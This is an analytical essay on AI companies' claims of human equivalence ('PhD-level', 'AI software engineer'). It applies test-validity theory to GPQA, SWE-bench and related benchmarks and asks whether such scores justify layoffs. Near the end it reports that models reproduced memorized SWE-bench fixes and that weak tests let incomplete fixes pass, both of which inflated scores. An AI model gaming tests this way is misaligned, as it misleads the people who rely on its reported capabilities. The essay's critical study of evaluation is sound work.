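# Claims that AI matches human workers: how they are made and whether they justify replacing staff

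## What a claim of human equivalence says, and what it would have to show

A human-equivalence claim is a statement that an AI system performs at the level of a named kind of person, such as a PhD, a junior engineer or a customer support agent. AI companies make these claims to sell products and to describe where the technology is going. Some employers now also make them to explain why they need fewer staff. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. Psychologists who design school and employment tests have long studied what a score can show about later performance, and their methods also apply to AI systems.

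### The labels and the evidence that came with them

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced its coding system, Devin, in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). The page was written for engineering teams that might buy the system, and it closes with an invitation to "hire Devin". Its main evidence was a score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of the set, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. This was a large improvement, but Cognition was calling Devin a software engineer when it failed on about six in every seven problems.

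OpenAI's "PhD" label dates from September 2024, when the company released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 beat them. The company added that this result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve.

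Eleven months later, OpenAI was using the "PhD-level" label without tying it to the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) told the public that using the model would be something like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that it felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. The evidence on the launch page included a score of 94.6% on a competition mathematics exam for high school students and an internal comparison on tasks from more than 40 occupations, in which GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases. That result falls well short of expertise in "any topic", and the same page warned readers that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional".

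On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer that you have at your company". He cited no test for this claim. Nolan (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*, also quotes him saying that the system would be "really expensive to run" at the beginning. Around Meta's earnings report later that month, he repeated the comparison, this time referring to the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025).

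Claims from 2026 go further. In February Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* to expect "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". Fortune (2026) reports that he expected most work done at a computer, including accounting, law, marketing and project management, to be fully automated within a year to 18 months. In September OpenAI made a much narrower claim, that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), written for the public and policymakers, defines the intern as a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence was records of how OpenAI's own researchers used their coding agents and how often the agents succeeded.

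### Validity, and the four steps from a score to a layoff

A *construct* is a quality that test designers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical ability or skill at software engineering. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion that someone draws from a score. Samuel Messick, the psychologist who gave the idea its best-known modern form, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and to any action they take because of that meaning, and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". For example, an accounting exam can be good evidence that candidates know the tax rules but poor evidence that they could run a finance department.

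Messick described two ways a conclusion drawn from a test score can be wrong. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of what it is meant to measure, or something else may affect the score, as when some pupils taking a reading test already know the text. For an AI system, this second fault can raise or lower the score. A model that was trained on the exam questions will score too high, while a model that knows the accounting but cannot open the spreadsheet will score too low.

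Benchmark designers often skip this work. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half either used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or didn't define it, and slightly less than half were published without any argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which seems too strong, because a test may still turn out to predict something even if its designer never checked what it measures.

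Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned validity into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down every inference between the performance and the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies this to machine learning with the formula M ∧ A → I, which means that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. Where the evidence for an assumption is weak, the remedy is to narrow the inference, which is roughly what OpenAI did in its caveat about o1.

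Some theorists consider validity a property of the test and ask whether what it is meant to measure causes the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that view as compatible with Kane's. The dispute matters little for staffing decisions, because even if a test measured accounting knowledge perfectly, a firm would still not know whether it could manage without accountants.

For AI and jobs, Kane's inferences make a chain of four steps:

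1. **Scoring**: from what the system did to a score.
2. **Generalization**: from the score to the wider class of tasks that the test samples.
3. **Extrapolation**: from those tasks to real work.
4. **Decision**: from performance in real work to an action, such as a layoff.

A finance director might read that an AI system "scores 90% on an accounting test" and conclude that the firm can cut ten accountants.

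The director needs to know how the 90% was scored, including who wrote the answer key, what counted as correct and how many attempts the system had. The number of attempts can change the score substantially. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 edition of the high school mathematics exam with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The grader may also have checked only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines the test code for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and finds that in 13 of them a system could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. Similarly, an accounting test that checked only the total would pass a ledger with made-up entries.

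Generalization means that the system would do about as well on other questions of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent random draws from one population of questions, and there are enough of them. The standard error of the system's score helps to judge whether there are enough. If the system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 90% on 100 questions, that is three percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 84% and 96%. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

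The independence condition is harder to check from outside, because it depends on what the developer did in training. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI paid another company to create FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it later used to advertise its o3 model. The two companies kept the arrangement quiet until the release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to take this part of the second step on trust.

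At the extrapolation step, the director has to infer from the AI system's exam answers how well it would handle the firm's books. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who design medical and other professional tests, describes this as the inference that a test result reflects meaningful performance in real life. A realistic test setting helps, but more direct evidence comes from *predictive validity*, meaning how well a score forecasts a later outcome that matters, here performance in real work. Exams for human accountants can rely on the assumption that a person who passes can usually also telephone a client, notice a missing invoice and remember last year's audit. Those abilities tend to come with the person, so nobody examines them closely. An AI system may have them or lack them, and the exam score gives little indication which.

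Tests often leave out this part of the work. Hua and colleagues treat writing a grant evaluation from a selected set of documents as a different kind of work from writing one after searching a whole archive, because in the first case someone has already chosen the evidence. They similarly distinguish making a decision from drafting for the person who makes it. The best evidence for the finance director would be a trial on the firm's own books over several month-ends, with accountants doing the same books for comparison and someone counting the errors on both sides.

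Even if that trial goes well, the decision step still depends on facts about the firm that no test of the system can supply. If the tasks in the trial take up 40% of the accountants' time, automating all of them frees the equivalent of four people out of ten. If checking the system's output uses a quarter of the saved time, the figure falls to three. The director would also have to know what an undetected error costs, who signs the accounts, whether the remaining work can be divided neatly among fewer people, and whether the firm could rehire if the system performed poorly. Messick treated such questions as part of validity because he held that anyone who acts on a score has to justify the action as well as the interpretation.

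An employer can start at the third step of the chain by trying a system on its own work, and it can then ignore exam scores. A system with a mediocre score may do well in such a trial, and one with a high score may do badly.

### Which human, which tasks, what conditions, what cost

"Equivalent", like "taller", needs a comparison. A complete claim of equivalence includes a *human baseline*, which is the human result used for comparison, along with who produced it and under what conditions. It also includes the tasks, the conditions for the machine, and the price.

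Test conditions alone can decide whether a system is described as an average contestant or a gold medallist. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, under the same rules as the contestants (ten hours, six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem). It scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored about 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Which description is fair depends on the use. A firm that can test thousands of candidate programs automatically might reasonably care about the higher score, but one that has to check each program by hand should care about the lower one.

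Claims that an AI matches a type of worker rarely include a price. OpenAI's account of its AI research intern is an exception. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers, but an employer elsewhere would pay roughly that much on top of the salary of the researcher who directs the agents.

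That researcher is the reason to separate *assistance*, in which a person works with AI, from *substitution*, in which AI does the work in that person's place. Evidence of assistance does not show that substitution would work. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Without the human, some of those tasks would have failed. The company also reported that its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

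Product descriptions often mix claims of substitution and assistance. Cognition called Devin an engineer, which suggests substitution, but the same text called it a "teammate" whose finished tasks a human engineer would review. Assistance can also lead to layoffs. If nine people with AI can do the work that ten did before, a firm may let one go even though the AI is not equivalent to any of them. The claim that would justify that layoff is about the output of the nine, so comparing an AI to a PhD has little bearing on it.

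### Three uses of a label

Much of the talk about human-level AI is marketing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business buyers from September 2026, offers the model for "the most demanding professional work" and supports this with customer quotations, benchmark scores and prices. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the talk around GPT-5 might be "mostly marketing", and Branford and Kraft call benchmarks an important marketing tool. They quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who admitted that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Businesses have some protection because they can try a product on their own work and stop paying for it, so loose advertising does limited harm as long as nobody treats it as a finding.

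Forecasts have to meet a different standard, because the system does not exist yet. A useful forecast has a date and a way to tell whether it came true. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* recounts that in October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. In September 2026, the company announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI made that judgment itself, but it published its definition and measurements, so others can dispute it. Suleyman's forecast of "human-level performance" on most professional tasks has a deadline in August 2027 and will be much harder to score. An employer who dismisses people because of a forecast is relying on a system that nobody has tested, so not even the first step of the chain is in place.

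A claim of human equivalence needs the strongest evidence when it is used to justify a staffing decision. That decision depends on every earlier step in the argument, so a gap in any of them weakens it. Mistakes mostly harm people who had no part in choosing the product, and a dismissed team is hard to reassemble. Employers nonetheless often cite AI when they cut jobs. *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the end of July employers had attributed to AI nearly 113,000 of the job cuts announced in the United States that year, about 24% of the total. In 2024, the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said AI had helped to shrink the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads".

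By the summer of 2026 other companies were avoiding linking job cuts to AI. Etsy cut 220 jobs and said that AI was changing the skills it needed but had not driven the decision. Microsoft said that AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles it had just eliminated. Axios attributes the change to pressure from two audiences, since investors want proof that spending on AI pays off and employees do not want to hear that their managers are thinking of replacing them. Both pressures affect how companies word their announcements, whether or not anyone has run a trial, so a company's stated reason for a cut is weak evidence either way about what its AI can do.

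## Exam scores and the "PhD-level" label

OpenAI's claim that o1 beat people with PhDs came from one multiple-choice test, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Researchers built the test with unusual care, and outsiders who rerun it get scores similar to those AI companies report. The evidence on human performance is weaker, and within a year the claim had grown from three sciences to every subject.

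### How researchers built GPQA

David Rein and colleagues wanted science questions that a clever person with a search engine would usually get wrong. They paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write multiple-choice questions with four options. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also answered each question, with unrestricted use of the web.

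*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA in its experiments, describes it as a 448-question test. The people from other fields got 34% right, although they spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Blind guessing gets 25%. The specialists, who held PhDs in the relevant fields or were studying for them, got 65%.

A specialist could miss a question by making a mistake or because the question was faulty. Rein's team read the specialists' comments and found that in about a quarter of the misses, the specialist had admitted a mistake. Crediting those answers raises the specialists' score from 65% to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions might have had a disputed or wrong answer. Both scores cover every question the team collected, including some that it later dropped.

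From the New World, a commentary site, points out that the "non-experts" were themselves PhD candidates in other subjects. Many GPQA questions take several steps of calculation, so the site goes too far when it concludes that the test measures narrow expertise and not reasoning. But its point about the non-experts does change what "PhD-level" can mean here, because a chemist with a doctorate would count as a non-expert on the physics questions. The specialists scored 65% in their own fields, and nobody in the study reached that level in all three sciences, so a model that does has a breadth that none of the human participants showed.

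### Why the Diamond subset has no built-in human score

AI companies usually report results on a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Rein's team also included some questions that one expert got right and the other missed through an obvious slip. The filter is a sensible way to find hard questions with reliable answers for testing machines.

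Selecting questions this way also makes the specialists' own accuracy on Diamond useless as a baseline. If a teacher deleted every exam question that either of two pupils got wrong, both pupils would have perfect marks on the rest, whatever they knew. The non-experts' scores are biased downward because at most one of three answered each question correctly, so their average cannot exceed 33%.

The distortion could be large. If every question were sound and each of the two specialists had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly, both would be right on about 42% of them. Those two specialists would score 100% on the questions that were kept, while a new specialist would still score 65%. In practice questions differ in difficulty and the filter keeps the ones that specialists find easier, so a new specialist would score somewhere between 65% and 100%. Only testing new specialists can show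 the true figure.

The 65% expert accuracy on the complete set can't be used as the expert score for the Diamond questions, because the complete set included faulty questions on which even a perfect specialist would lose marks. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public ranking of AI models, still lists 65% as the accuracy of PhD experts on the 198 Diamond questions.

Filtering can distort a machine's score in the same way. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, rejected any question that a leading AI model could already answer. This is partly why scores were low when the exam came out in early 2025. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, report that GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. By January 2026 the best model had reached 38.3%.

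### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI avoided the Diamond problem by recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the questions. o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% using the most common answer among 64 attempts, so extra attempts helped far less than on the mathematics exam. The experts scored 69.7%, according to a chart in the announcement. A *Nature* news story excerpted by Human Progress gave the figure as just under 70%. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page also lists 69.7% but credits it, apparently by mistake, to the original GPQA paper.

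A lead of about eight points on 198 questions is not decisive. If one expert answered each question once, the standard error is about three points for each score and a little over four for the difference. The lead is less than two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Vals AI's own test of o1, the model scored 73.2%.

The average also hid large differences between subjects. With a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not publish the experts' scores by subject, so o1 may have scored well above the physicists and below the chemists.

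OpenAI said in its opening paragraph that o1 exceeded PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark of science problems. Its caveat, that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, came much further down the page. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's new o1 models push AI to PhD-level intelligence* changed accuracy to intelligence in its headline, although the article limited the claim to physics, chemistry and biology. By the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the claim was no longer limited to the sciences. Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and then, as quoted by Smith (2025) in *Fortune*, called GPT-5 "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything, any area you need".

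OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 85.7% on Diamond, too far above the experts' score for chance to explain the gap. By then the company could have made its 2024 claim about science questions with more confidence. But the score did not measure ability in law, plumbing or history, and nobody had tested the high school and college students in Altman's comparison.

### What makes a human baseline fair

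The most detailed guidance on how to report a human baseline comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what AI developers should publish when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and drew on a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues. Their rules cover only reporting, so a developer could follow them all and still run a poor study, but the required details would let readers spot the problems.

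"Expert" can mean many things, so McCaslin and colleagues want the report to include how many people took part, their exact fields, their education or professional experience, and how the developer found them. If all the experts came from one research group, the report should include that too. The number of people matters because the average of a small group depends heavily on who is in it.

Time, tools and pay affect the result just as much. People who have three minutes per question, no calculator and a flat fee will do worse than they could, and the AI will look better by comparison. The standard therefore includes questions about how long participants had and how long they spent, whether they could use the internet or specialist software, and what incentive they had to try hard. Its model answer, written for an imaginary company, describes 15 experts who had eight hours and open internet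 access but no AI tools, and who earned $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

Developers should also disclose any difference between the test they give people and the test they give the model. To save money, they sometimes give people a shortened version or only the questions in each person's field. Both choices can be reasonable, but a specialist who answers only chemistry questions is doing a different task from a model that answers every question.

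OpenAI's o1 announcement meets few of these requirements. It gives the experts' score and says that OpenAI recruited them and that they had PhDs, but it doesn't say how many there were, what fields they were in, or what time, tools and pay they had. OpenAI was not unusual in this. *STREAM* appeared almost a year after the announcement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with it and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few were in none of the reports.

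*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, has a much stronger human baseline. It comes from 24 researchers with direct experience of their assigned tasks, many of whom had recently worked at places such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two people attempted every task, with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The human score for each task is the best attempt, not the average, so a system that falls short of it might still match most people in the field.

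A model's score also depends on how the test is run. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute recorded 65.2% on Diamond for GPT-5.1, in a run that finished the whole test in about two minutes. Vals AI lists the same model at 86.6%. The first score is below the one OpenAI measured for PhD experts, and the second is well above it. The model probably scored lower in the shorter run because it did very little reasoning.

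### How often benchmarks meet these standards

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. Branford and Kraft cite the headline finding of *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out unsuitable papers to leave 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. The reviewers then answered the same 21 questions about each paper.

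About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks had a disputed definition or none. About a third (32.4%) compared models with a human baseline. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most would have lacked a calculation like the one above for o1 and the PhD experts. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

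These percentages are approximate. One reviewer handled most papers alone, and on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some behind the best-known claims. Bean and colleagues judge a popular set of grade school mathematics problems generally valid for its stated purpose, but they object to treating its scores as a measure of general logical reasoning.

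### What a saturated exam can still show

On September 1, 2026, the highest GPQA Diamond score listed by Vals AI was 95.45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 26 models scored above 90%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer distinguishes between them. Artificial Analysis has since recorded 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Scores on the Diamond questions may have almost no room left to rise. For *FindTheFlaws*, a set of worked solutions with marked errors, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 validators, 17 of them with PhDs, recheck the questions. The team marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question's author. The validators could see a worked solution, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true number could be higher. A model that missed only those seven would score 96.5%. A higher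 score might mean only that the model is good at guessing what a mistaken question writer had in mind.

Differences between the top scores are therefore close to meaningless. Vals AI asks each question in two formats, for 396 answers per model, and the first-place model leads the second by one answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI testing, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Ulurmak and Kurban add that saturation does not make a benchmark invalid but does weaken any conclusion drawn from a small gap between scores.

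A saturated test is still useful as a minimum standard. A model that scores 60% on Diamond today is clearly behind on scientific knowledge, and a buyer can find that out at little expense. The test also lets buyers compare the prices of models that perform equally well. On the Vals AI list, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.4%, but Claude Fable 5.1 costs about 13 times as much per token. Past scores also show how much models have improved. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, o1 scored 78% in September 2024, and scores had reached around 95% two years later.

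Developers appear to have scored their models accurately. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reran the test on the best model from each of eight developers and found no significant difference from the developers' own figures. The rerun cannot rule out that models saw the questions during training, because memorization would raise the score in both runs. Bean and colleagues think such exposure is likely for popular benchmarks even when developers act in good faith.

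Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its main example of an outdated kind of test, one that is text-only, easy to grade, and made up of tasks human experts can finish within hours. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these features, for example by having editors or contest judges assess AI work as they already assess people's. It still considers reasoning tests useful because they can help show whether poor reasoning caused an AI to fail at a long practical task.

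### Why the bar exam works for people

Lawyers in the United States must pass a bar exam, and several AI models have passed versions of it. Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, use the exam to explain why human tests mislead when machines take them. They write that a person who does well will probably make a competent lawyer, because the knowledge needed to pass carries over to the job, but that an AI's score measures "only performance on the test itself".

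They offer no data for the first claim, but it is plausible. An accounting exam works for people because those who pass also tend to have the abilities it doesn't test. Similarly, law graduates' years of study, interest in the subject and habit of finishing difficult work raise their exam marks and also help them with clients, deadlines and negotiation.

We can't assume that the same link holds for a system that learned law another way. Even within the subject an exam tests, a model's score can be misleading. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, the high school mathematics contest that OpenAI used to evaluate o1. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score is little evidence of how well a language model handles large ones. This hardly matters for people, since anyone who can solve the problems can usually do longer calculations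 too.

Riemer and Peter go too far, though, when they say that the score shows nothing beyond the test. An employer or a researcher could check whether an exam predicts a model's work. They could give 20 models with a wide range of bar exam scores the same legal work, have lawyers grade it blind, and see whether the models with higher scores did better. If so, the exam would have predictive validity for models doing that kind of work. The study would need models whose scores differ, which is another reason a saturated test is a poor guide. Nobody can use it to rank 26 models with almost the same mark.

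### When "PhD-level" is too modest

In one respect, the "PhD-level" label now understates what AI can do. Universities award PhDs for original research, while GPQA's questions have answers that are already known. By 2026 AI systems were producing new results on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof in his October blog post *The Mathocalypse*, where Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, calls the construction completely new. Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Both proofs come with computer-checked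 versions.

Few people with PhDs have done anything comparable. Benchmark scores had also been rising. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. An employer who took "PhD-level" literally would underestimate such a system's ability to solve well-defined mathematical problems.

Proofs are an unusually favorable case, however, because the problem is already on paper, nobody has to collect data, and the system can use a proof checker to test its answer. Most researchers also have to decide which question is worth a year of work, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and persuade skeptical colleagues. R&D World describes a trial in which AI agents had six days and a budget of $3,000 each to do research from start to finish. The agents were capable at reviewing the literature, writing code and running experiments. But they kept pursuing weak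 hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

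## Coding tests and the "junior engineer" label

Software engineering offers better evidence than science exams about whether AI can do a job, because a computer can run the code an AI system writes and check the result. Companies have also compared AI with employees most directly in this field, as in Cognition's "AI software engineer" and Zuckerberg's "mid-level engineer". Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench, and from tests that copied its method.

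### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a score

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. Anyone can report a bug there by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and may merge it into the official version. The coding test SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, along with the changes that resolved them.

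For each problem, the AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the system has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The rest passed before and should still pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. The system gets credit only if every test passes, so a fix that is nearly right scores the same as no fix.

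Some of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct answers. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem, and kept the best 500, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

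Most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers expected an engineer who knew the code to fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. The reviewers expected only three problems to take more than four hours. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The time estimates may be too low. When engineers working for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fixed four of the "under 15 minutes" problems, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

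An engineer who picks up a bug report at work does much more than this. She may have to ask the person who reported the bug what they expected to happen, or decide that it isn't worth fixing. She writes the tests, explains her change to a reviewer and revises it. Then she releases it without interrupting the service, and may have to return to the code a year later when something else depends on it. Hua and colleagues point out that SWE-bench ends before code review and deployment. The screening for SWE-bench Verified also removed unclear reports, which makes the scoring fairer but removes the task of finding out what someone wants.

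Brand and Denain still think that a very high score would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects without help. They add that a score depends on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with another. A company that connects the same model to different software should not expect the advertised score.

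### Devin's launch score and a month of ordinary tasks

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains how the company obtained the 13.86% score that it published with the "AI software engineer" label. Devin worked alone for up to 45 minutes on each of 570 problems and solved 79. Cognition deleted the later history of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix. The best earlier system had solved 4.80%, even when told which files to edit. Cognition also described weaknesses in the test, including a problem that could be solved only by writing an error message whose exact wording wasn't in the bug report.

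Ten months after the launch, Whitaker, Flath and Husain (2025) described in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* how their team at the research company Answer.AI had given Devin 20 tasks from its own work. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, with three inconclusive. It copied data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a small application to check claims about where the planets were on past dates. But it could not collect a researcher's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, and it spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support. One team member struggled for hours with Devin's attempt at a new feature, then wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

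Devin succeeded on three of 20 tasks, or 15%, close to its benchmark score of 13.86%. The match is partly luck, since with so few tasks the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and the team did not pick its tasks at random. Still, the benchmark score would have been a roughly accurate forecast of how often Devin would succeed. The "junior engineer" label misled people. Whitaker and his colleagues also could not tell in advance which tasks would succeed, so they couldn't give Devin only the ones it was good at.

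Coding agents have improved greatly since then. Amplifying, which tracks their public activity, counted 83,590 pull requests by Devin on GitHub in the eight weeks to October 18, 2026, of which project owners merged 70.4%. That figure is not comparable with the 15%, because users now give Devin work they expect it to manage and can correct it before merging. Only 13.1% of the merged requests had a recorded review, so in many cases nobody may have looked closely. Still, project owners would not have merged nearly 59,000 changes if Devin rarely worked.

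Cognition has also become more careful in how it describes Devin. Eighteen months after the launch, it tried to grade Devin against the skill levels that companies use for human engineers and found this difficult. It called Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". Cognition has an interest in making its product look good, but separate ratings for the two skills are more useful to a buyer than the original label.

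### Two benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and then dropped

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

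In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For one problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests require a function called get_annotation, so a model could fix the reported bug properly and still fail because it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for fixes that the issue didn't describe. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three bugs. The model received a description of only one but had to fix all three to pass.

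About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. A system that fixed every reported bug but could not guess unstated requirements would therefore score no more than about 84%, and the best systems were already close to that.

Leaked answers, by contrast, had raised scores. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On a Django problem, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that was not in the issue and that Django had introduced in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's ID to do so. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen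 in training.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to drop the test, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI published the examples, which include its own model, so the case against the test does not depend on trusting the company.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months of that benchmark's early results, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited it too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have the same faults as the earlier benchmark's tasks. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This explains how a model could score 80.3% when only about 70% of the tasks are sound. To reach that score, even a model that passed every sound task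 would have needed to pass about a third of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Tests that grade agents as senior engineers

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid these problems. DeepSWE uses invented tasks inside real projects, so a model cannot have memorized the original fix. ProgramBench tests whether an AI system can recreate a whole program. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, built with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses 100 real changes, half of them private, from 12 projects.

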